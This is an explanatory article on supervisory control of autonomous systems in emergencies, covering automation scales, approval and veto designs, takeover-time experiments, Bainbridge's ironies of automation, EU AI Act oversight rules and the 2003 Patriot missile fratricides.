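# Supervisory control of autonomous systems in emergency decisions

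## What supervisory control is and what an emergency changes

In supervisory control, a person called the supervisor sets a machine's goals and limits, watches it work and steps in from time to time, while a computer controls it from moment to moment. Airliners on autopilot, power stations, spacecraft and driverless taxis run this way at least part of the time. The supervisor may be on board, in a control room or on another planet. An emergency strains this division of labour, because the machine may have to act before the supervisor understands what is happening.

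The technical meaning of supervisory control depends on the control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing and correcting. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it reads next. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report for the US National Research Council, reserves the strict sense of "supervisory control" for systems where the computer closes such a loop through its own sensors and effectors (motors, valves and other parts that act on the world). People set the starting conditions, receive information and make occasional adjustments. The computer can therefore respond to something its supervisor has not yet seen. It cannot do this in the looser sense that the report also allows, where it only condenses data for a display or turns a person's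 commands into detailed movements.

The term "supervisory control" comes from office management, where a manager gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's role into five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. An airline crew, for example, plans a route, enters it into the flight computer, watches the aircraft follow it, takes over to avoid a storm, and chooses a better route next time. Small adjustments during monitoring take little time, intervening with new instructions takes longer, and learning feeds back into planning only over long intervals. In a fast emergency, the supervisor has time to monitor and intervene at most, so any planning has to be done beforehand.

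Supervisory control falls between two simpler arrangements, direct remote driving and operation without human oversight. In direct remote driving, a person steers a distant vehicle with a joystick and makes every correction by hand. The roboticist Fong and colleagues treat direct driving and supervisory control as the ends of a sliding scale of human involvement. A machine that nobody oversees, such as a naval mine, falls beyond the supervisory end of that scale.

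### Origins on the Moon and under the sea

Supervisory control grew out of the problem of operating machines over long distances. A radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon, so a person on Earth who moves a robot arm there sees the result more than two seconds later. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a remote unit with its own computer that could make limited decisions while people supervised it from home base. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later wrote in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that by 1965 laboratory experiments had revealed the trouble that delay causes, and that the lunar lander Surveyor then demonstrated it on a real mission. People working through a delay tend to move a little, wait for the picture and move again. Supervisory control avoids most of this waiting because the remote computer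 makes the rapid corrections itself.

Sheridan also notes that supervisory control helps even without a delay, because a remote arm may need to avoid a collision or keep hold of a slipping object faster than a distant person can react. This argument for letting the machine act first in an emergency is about as old as the field.

Undersea work was the other early testing ground, because divers were expensive and often died. A system under development at Sheridan's laboratory in the late 1970s could take a nut off a bolt. The person showed the arm where the nut was and set a force threshold. The arm then gripped the nut, turned it, pulled and measured the resistance. If the resistance was strong, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm turned it again. The person could stop everything with a button, or take over at once by pulling on the control stick.

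Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, came out of the same research and gave the field its best-known tool, a scale of automation with ten levels. In the simplified version that Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces, the levels run roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
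4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person.
10. It acts alone and ignores the person.

A single level of automation is often too crude to describe a machine. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore grade four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The collision-avoidance system on airliners shows why this helps. It automatically tracks nearby aircraft, predicts a collision and selects a manoeuvre such as a climb. But the version Inagaki describes cannot move the aircraft's controls, so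 he puts it at level 4 for both decision and action. The pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre, and should begin it within five seconds. Even when sensing and analysis are fast, the slowest stage limits how quickly the whole response can happen.

### Four ways to divide authority

Most designs for emergencies use one of four arrangements, two of which are approval and veto. In an approval arrangement, the machine proposes an action and waits until a person agrees, as when a bank holds an unusual payment until the customer confirms it. In a veto arrangement, the machine acts after a set time unless a person stops it, as when lift doors close by themselves unless somebody presses the button. Sheridan and Hennessy use an attendant holding the lift doors for a late passenger as their simplest case of supervisory control.

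In advance delegation, people write the rules beforehand and the machine applies them alone, like a fire sprinkler that opens at a temperature chosen when the building was built. In a request arrangement, the machine works alone and calls a person only when it is unsure, as a supermarket self-service till does when the weight in the bagging area does not match the goods scanned.

Approval is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a veto is level 6, and advance delegation is level 7 or above. The request arrangement has no level of its own because the machine moves between working alone and waiting.

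In an emergency, the most important feature of each arrangement is what happens when the supervisor does nothing, whether from surprise, distraction or a broken link. A machine that needs approval does not act, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. A designer choosing between the two is therefore choosing whether a late response risks a missed action or a wrong one. Under advance delegation, the supervisor's silence changes nothing, and the outcome depends on how well people foresaw the situation. The request arrangement fails when the machine is wrong but confident, because it then sends no request.

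Large systems mix automatic and human control. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, extreme conditions electronically trigger the main safeguards, including inserting boron rods and injecting coolant. Control-room staff then take follow-up actions, and they manage lesser failures entirely themselves.

### The dispute over "the loop"

Writers on AI and on weapons usually use different terms for these choices, saying that a person is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". People use these phrases so loosely that one 2026 paper tries to make them more precise and another favors dropping them.

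Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. For Baum and Laux, moving from approval to veto (level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale) changes the kind of role the person has, although it looks like any other step on the scale. They count rules set beforehand as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, provided that people can inspect the results and revise the rules. Their example is emergency braking in a car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance.

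Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop is a poor metaphor for decision systems. They grant that Sheridan's early diagrams showed a real loop, with information flowing from sensors and instructions flowing back to actuators. In most AI decision systems, however, information arrives from many places, a decision comes out, and nothing routinely goes back to the sources. Their larger complaint is that "human in the loop" reassures people without evidence, much as "greenwashing" does about the environment. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks.

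The two positions are closer than they look, since on both, a person's place in a diagram guarantees nothing. The objection about missing return paths hardly applies to rockets or aircraft, which have literal control loops, but the complaint about false reassurance does. Baum and Laux themselves use "human oversight" only when the person is prepared for the task and able to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, similarly defines oversight as actively monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene (EDPS, 2025). In *The End of the Loop*, a law article on military AI, DiNapoli (2026) sets aside the person's place in the loop and asks how, and how far, people keep control. In an emergency, that depends first of all on how much time they have.

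### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment at which action still helps. Everything in the response has to fit inside it:

detection + transmission + understanding + decision + action < time budget

The time spent understanding the situation is easy to leave out of this sum, and it may well be the longest item. The part of the sum from the alert until a person is back in control is called the takeover time, and experimenters have measured it in several settings.

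In an invented example, an uncrewed ferry crosses a harbour at 5 metres per second while a supervisor monitors it from shore. A kayak comes out from behind a barge 90 metres ahead. The ferry needs 40 metres to stop once its engines reverse, so they must reverse within the next 50 metres, which gives a time budget of 10 seconds. The times below are also invented.

| Step | Supervisor on shore | Computer on board |
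|---|---|---|
| Detection by the ferry's sensors | 1 s | 1 s |
| Transmission, there and back | 1 s | 0 s |
| Understanding | 6 s | 0.3 s |
| Decision | 2 s | 0.2 s |
| Action, until the engines reverse | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Total** | **11 s** | **2.5 s** |

The supervisor is one second too late, while the computer has 7.5 seconds to spare. That is not enough time for a veto, in which the ferry announces that it will stop and then waits for an objection, because the supervisor needs nine seconds to receive the message, understand it, decide and reply. Slowing down helps more. At half the speed, with the same braking force, the ferry stops in 10 metres and the time budget grows to 32 seconds, which is enough even for an approval arrangement.

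The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes at least five seconds for human judgement between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* reject short windows because they reinforce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Five seconds would not have been enough for the ferry's supervisor, and a fixed minimum seems hard to defend without knowing how much a supervisor has to understand.

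In practice, people can have even less time. If an engine fails during an aircraft's take-off run, Inagaki writes, the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin to pull back the throttles. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) concluded that when a failure in an industrial plant develops within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When a failure develops more slowly, operators can "buy time" with responses practised until they need no thought. Automatic shutdown is the simple answer where it is cheap and leaves the system in a safe state, one it can hold until help arrives, but an aircraft in the air cannot shut down.

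### When delegation pays

A person who could act in time is not necessarily the better choice, and a machine that is faster may be wrong more often. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, treat the choice as a matter of expected value. Their method takes the probability that a failure is real, the rates at which the person and the machine miss real failures or raise false alarms, and the cost of each kind of mistake. For an emergency the comparison also needs a term for delay. Delegation pays when

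expected harm from machine error < expected harm from human error + expected cost of delay

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gas alarm sounds in a factory. One alarm in ten is real. Ignoring a real leak costs 1,000 units of harm, and shutting the factory down for nothing costs 10. The automatic system misses 4% of real leaks and shuts down for 30% of false ones. Its expected harm per alarm is

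0.1 × 0.04 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.30 × 10 = 6.7

An experienced supervisor misses 2% and shuts down wrongly for 5%:

0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 2.45

Judged on accuracy alone, the supervisor does much better than the machine. But a real leak does 10 units of harm for every minute it continues, or an average of 1 unit per minute across all alarms. If the supervisor is in the building and takes two minutes, the total harm is 4.45 units and the person should decide. If the supervisor is at home and takes ten minutes, the total is 12.45 units and the machine should act. The answer changes when the delay reaches four and a quarter minutes, even though the accuracy of both stays the same.

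In real emergencies, harm rarely grows this steadily with each minute of delay. It may stay small until the time budget runs out and then jump, after which a correct decision no longer helps. The probabilities are also hard to estimate for events that almost never happen. Still, the reasoning can give definite results. Inagaki applied it to the failed engine, where the standard rule is to stop below a certain decision speed and to continue above it. He proved, within his model, that neither the pilot nor the computer should hold authority throughout. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below the decision speed. The computer should decide close to that speed if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alert is genuine. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

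Another option is to help the pilot decide faster. After an "engine failure" message, the pilot should stop the takeoff below the decision speed and continue above it, so Inagaki suggested that the display show the required action instead. In experiments, he and two colleagues found that better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than shifting authority between pilot and computer.

The best level also depends on what one wants to minimise. Inagaki and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 of the scale in simulations of a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Level 6, where staff can veto the machine's action, gave the shortest expected time to complete the procedure. Level 7, where the machine acts and then reports, put the least mental load on the staff. Leaving the person to choose when to hand over has a drawback because people need help most when they have the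 least attention to spare for arranging it, a point Inagaki takes from the engineer William Rouse.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The analysis so far treats the supervisor's skill as a fixed number. Bainbridge argued, in work that still shapes the field, that automation itself changes that skill. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. When a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than average but have had little chance to practise.

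The fine timing of manual control deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. People are also slow to recall knowledge they seldom use. A supervisor lacks the understanding of the plant's current state that a person builds up by controlling it. Bainbridge noted that staff taking over manual control of a plant might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor does not have that time in an emergency.

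Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person, Bainbridge wrote, cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they fail. A good automatic controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. An employer cannot give the monitoring to an untrained person either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that such a person would not know what to look for.

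Her remedies were regular periods of hands-on control and practice on simulators. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she argued that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

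In the gas alarm example, the supervisor who missed 2% of leaks had regular practice. If years of uneventful monitoring raised that figure to 6%, the delay at which the machine becomes the better choice would fall from four and a quarter minutes to fifteen seconds. If the factory then handed the decision to the machine, the supervisor would lose what practice remained.

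## Experiments on how quickly and how well people intervene

Most measurements of how fast a supervisor can intervene come from research on automated cars. In a partly automated car, the driver must watch the road at all times and step in when something goes wrong. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, an alert to resume driving manually.

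Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies of automated driving with 4,556 participants. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average comes from an experiment in which the car counted down for a minute, so participants had no need to hurry. One of the fastest, 0.87 seconds, comes from an experiment in which people only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared.

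Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
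| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers with a larger time budget use more of it, checking the mirrors or adjusting their seat before they take over. The average takeover time therefore partly reflects how urgent the situation seemed.

For emergencies, 2.72 seconds is probably too optimistic. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, but drivers in a real emergency are usually facing one for the first time. The averages also left out drivers who never reacted. An average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In one experiment, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about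 one driver in 90 would need more than seven seconds.

Seven seconds is a common time budget in these experiments. Driving researchers count it from the takeover request, so it excludes the time the car needed to detect the problem. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Across the studies they compared, the recommended budget exceeded the average takeover time by six seconds. If the budget is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

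Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where participants face no physical danger. Liang and colleagues report that in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. Real danger may well make people faster, but speed is only part of a good intervention. Several studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but then braked or steered dangerously hard.

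A collision can remain a danger after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partly automated cars on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. For these cases, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of them, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. A car that is closing in continues to do so until the brakes take effect, so these results don't show that the drivers made things worse. But the time budget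 has to include the time between the takeover and the brakes taking effect.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

Experimenters usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees. A driver can do that without what human-factors researchers call "situation awareness", which means perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) summarises earlier research as finding that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. If that figure and the average takeover time both hold for the same driver, the driver steers for about four seconds without having fully regained it.

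Drivers seem to put their hands back on the wheel largely by reflex. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which the time people needed to get physically ready hardly changed across traffic situations. A steering-wheel sensor can therefore show that the driver is able to act, but not that they know what to do.

People supervising automation may fail to intervene in time even when they are looking at the danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes of driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which left little time to react. The experimenters had told some drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21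 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice or to fail to act because the machine gives no sign of trouble. The crashes look like the second form, under severe time pressure. The researchers themselves attributed them to a mismatch of expectations, in which drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. If so, making drivers look harder would not help. The researchers concluded that designers should either not rely on the driver at all or make sure the driver cannot mistake what the automation will leave undone.

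### A robot and its supervisor at cross purposes

People can become so absorbed in their own task that they fail to notice the machine acting, as happened in an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes the experiment, a search mission with a ground robot and a remote supervisor. The robot drove itself until it detected a target, and then the supervisor took manual control to identify the target on a video display. At that moment the experimenters triggered a battery failure, and the robot began driving back to base under its safety procedure.

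The screen showed the change in three ways: the battery icon went from green to orange, the control mode blinked twice from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared in green. Eye-tracking showed that 9 of 13 participants saw none of the relevant information. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot tried to return to base. Each could override the other's steering, so neither had final authority.

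The researchers call this narrowing of attention "attentional tunneling". A warning added to the screen may fail because the person is not looking at that part of it, so in a second experiment with 11 people, the researchers replaced the video for four seconds with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Nine people gave control back to the robot at once. The other two also understood the message but thought they had enough time to finish before the battery ran out.

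The groups were small, and the original signs were weak, since green lettering is an unusual way to signal an emergency. A louder alarm might have worked too, although Tessier and Dehais point to flight-simulator experiments in which people caught up in a conflict with the automation also missed auditory alarms. Losing the picture for four seconds, as the remedy requires, is harmless when the robot should be going home anyway, but it could cause an accident if the supervisor were steering around something the robot had not detected.

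### Monitoring cars and drones for hazards

Control-room supervisors may oversee very different kinds of vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people at Cranfield University monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone. Eight other vehicles surrounded the car, and 14 other drones surrounded the drone at three heights. In each trial, up to three of the surrounding vehicles converged on the monitored one at 15 metres per second. Participants pressed a key when they felt confident, then reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order.

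They did this with screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone, and with both. The position of a vibration on the body indicated where a hazard was coming from. After each trial, participants rated their own situation awareness and workload on standard questionnaires. The averages were:

| Vehicle and display | Awareness (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Car, screens only | 21.28 | 4.74 |
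| Car, vest only | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car, both | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone, screens only | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest only | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 21.52 | 5.79 |

Participants had lower awareness and a higher workload when monitoring the drone. The vest raised awareness without significantly changing workload. However, on the questions about understanding the situation, participants scored significantly better than with the screens alone only when they used the vest and screens together.

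These are ratings of how aware people felt. The questionnaire tends to reflect a person's confidence more than their actual knowledge, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a high score with the screens switched off may only mean that the vibrations were easy to interpret. Participants also had no time limit and never had to intervene. At that speed, a drone starting about 50 metres away arrives in 3.3 seconds. The experiment is useful for choosing displays, but it did not test whether anyone would have prevented a collision.

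### How many machines one person can supervise

Supervising several machines saves labour only if each can work unattended for a while. A standard estimate of how many one person can handle is called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to get it working again. If a security robot can patrol for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds, the fan-out, or number of robots one supervisor can handle, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. The supervisor can help four other robots while the first patrols alone, and the "+ 1" counts the first.

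This works only if the robots need help one after another. If smoke fills the building and all five stop at once, the supervisor reaches the last robot after 60 seconds. If each robot had to be moving again within 20 seconds, the supervisor would restart only one in time. Shared causes like this are typical of emergencies and can make a whole fleet of driverless taxis need help at once.

Requests also bunch up by chance. If the patrol and helping times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distributions usual in queueing theory, a robot waits an average of about 19 seconds before the supervisor turns to it, even though the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time. Such a team would look comfortably staffed in a workload survey but would be too slow for an emergency that must be handled within ten seconds.

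The formula also omits the time needed to work out which machine to help next. If that takes five seconds, the effective interaction time is 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to four.

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), sixteen people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that had eight minutes to carry objects out of a building. Each person sent the robots to their destinations and corrected their routes. For every pickup, the person also had to find a given city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for interpreting camera images. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

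People did best with four to six robots. The number of objects collected peaked at about six, while the number of robots lost rose steadily with the size of the team. With eight robots, people could have left two outside and scored as well as with six, but only three people did so. Most sent in too many and then spent the last minute trying to get them out without any objects. Part of the limit was poor judgement about how much to take on, in addition to a shortage of attention. Crandall and colleagues also tried using a computer model to choose which robot people should attend to. They concluded that such advice should guide supervisors without dictating to them, because small changes in the situation can make the model wrong.

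### When to take back control

So far, this section has covered how well people intervene once something has gone wrong. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) ask when a person should take over from an AI agent during a long task, and when to hand the task back. In their main example, an AI agent writing software misreads a file, acts on the mistake and then treats the result as fact, so one error makes the next more likely.

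They represent this with a Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which events trigger further events:

current incident rate = background rate + what remains of the effect of each past incident

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent normally makes one error an hour. Each error raises the rate by two an hour, and this increase halves every ten minutes. Right after two errors in quick succession, the rate is five an hour. If no more errors follow, it falls to two after twenty minutes. A person therefore has the most reason to take over right after a cluster of errors, and less as time passes without another.

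In the model, the person is more reliable than the agent but costs more, and each handover has a cost. While in charge, the person chooses how much effort to put into checking, and checking makes errors less likely to cause more errors. The aim is the best combination of progress, final quality, stability and cost. A computer program learned by trial and error when to switch between the person and the agent, using a record of when past incidents happened.

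In simulation, the learned switching policy did better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout. When the agent started in charge, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 without switching. When the person started in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 without switching. (Higher is better, and the units have no meaning outside the model.) A similar program without the detailed memory of incidents scored −97.2 when the person started in charge, which was worse than never switching, so the ability to switch helped only when the timing was good.

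The best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly errors triggered other errors and on the fixed cost of human control. When the simulation started with the agent in charge, the person was in control 46.4% of the time in the standard case. This share fell to 0.9% when errors triggered others half as strongly, and rose to 73.6% when they triggered others 1.5 times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the share from 76.0% to 13.7%. An organisation would need good estimates of both quantities to set staffing levels with the model.

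Only the claim that errors cluster has support from recorded data. Yan and colleagues analysed 163 sessions of real coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In both, a model that used earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a model that did not. The coding test was small, with 52 incidents in the sessions set aside for it. The results on takeovers, checking and costs all come from simulation. Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly, and they leave out the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected in people who rarely take control.

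The model also does not describe an emergency stop. The supervisor sets how urgently to seek a handover, but the handover happens at a random moment. If the average wait is ten seconds, there is a 37% chance that the handover takes longer than that. The researchers say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which lies outside their model. The model's advice is better suited to the hours before an emergency, when small errors start to accumulate.

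### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Companies must design each system so that overseers can understand what it can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.

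As adopted in 2024, the Act applies to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to sixteen months. Article 14 does not directly govern most cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws, and the Act excludes military systems. It does cover AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas and water, where emergencies can also develop quickly.

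The experiments suggest that a system could have every feature on this list and still lack effective oversight. More than a quarter of the test-track drivers crashed into something they could see, even after being told the automation's limits. The supervisors at ISAE had working manual controls, but most did not know that the robot was already responding to a failure. According to Gaube and colleagues, people need both the understanding to recognise that they should intervene and the control to do it. They warn that poor arrangements can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the means to prevent it.

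Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to respond. It requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so the designer has to work out how much time a person needs. Gaube and colleagues also count slower work as oversight, such as engineers studying many runs of a system and then redesigning or retraining it. This can help even when an emergency moves too fast for someone to press a stop button.

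## Patriot missile crews in 2003: a veto with seconds to use it

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing all three crew members. Soldiers were supervising the system both times and had the power to prevent the launch. Investigators examined both losses in enough detail to show how useful that power was in practice.

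### How a battery engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a van with two people at the controls, and up to sixteen launchers. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer classifies each track by its flight path and other features. The crew see each classification as a symbol on a screen. One symbol stands for a ballistic missile, which falls on its target from a great height, and another for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and therefore threatens the battery itself. After launch, the Patriot missile flies towards a predicted meeting point, receives corrections by radio and finally tracks the target with its own radar, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

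One feature the computer uses is the response to an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends the signal by radio, and a device on a friendly aircraft responds with a code. If that device has failed, the aircraft sends no response, just like an enemy missile.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who has more than 35 years' experience with Patriot as an Army psychologist, describes two modes in which the crew can run the system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the crew approves, and in automatic mode, it fires unless the crew vetoes. In either mode, the crew can also abort a missile in flight.

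Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more air traffic could be mistaken for a missile. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. This guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because the steps needed to hit a ballistic missile are too fast and complicated for people to carry out. Hawley objects mainly that the mode is almost all or nothing, because the crew has few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

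### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an IFF signal and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) presents the findings of the RAF board of inquiry that reconstructed these events.

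The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the air traffic. They could send the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The aircrew therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

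The board concluded that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. As the Tornado's flight path changed, the computer would probably have reclassified it.

Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), puts the crew's time at less than ten seconds. He mentions the figure in passing, as an example of how quickly crews must deal with ballistic missiles, although the system had not classified the Tornado as one. The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure of a minute is probably the better guide to the whole decision.

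It is also somewhat unclear which mode the battery was in. The board wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests they approved the launch, but Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's habit of running Patriot in automatic mode.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

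On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that one battery mistook an aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake, and each report made everyone more confident in the others. The second battery concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending.

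According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. It fired at a false ballistic missile track caused by radar interference, but when the Patriot missile's seeker searched the area, it found the F/A-18.

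NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the findings as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version. The findings also state, without explaining how, that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The Washington Post reported instead that the centre ordered the launch itself.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he saw the launch and tried to evade. His father later said that the missiles hit in less than ten seconds, which was all the time anyone had to abort them. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting them. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

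Between the two losses, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

### Separating the causes

Both losses began with a wrong classification, but the errors were different. In the British aircraft's case, the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were so broad that an ordinary descent to land could meet them. The British board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. In the F/A-18's case, Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, several Patriot radars close together were following the same aircraft, and their pulses produced "ghost tracks" of missiles. Ding considers the ghost tracks hard to foresee. But testing had shown the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army neither corrected it nor included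 it in training.

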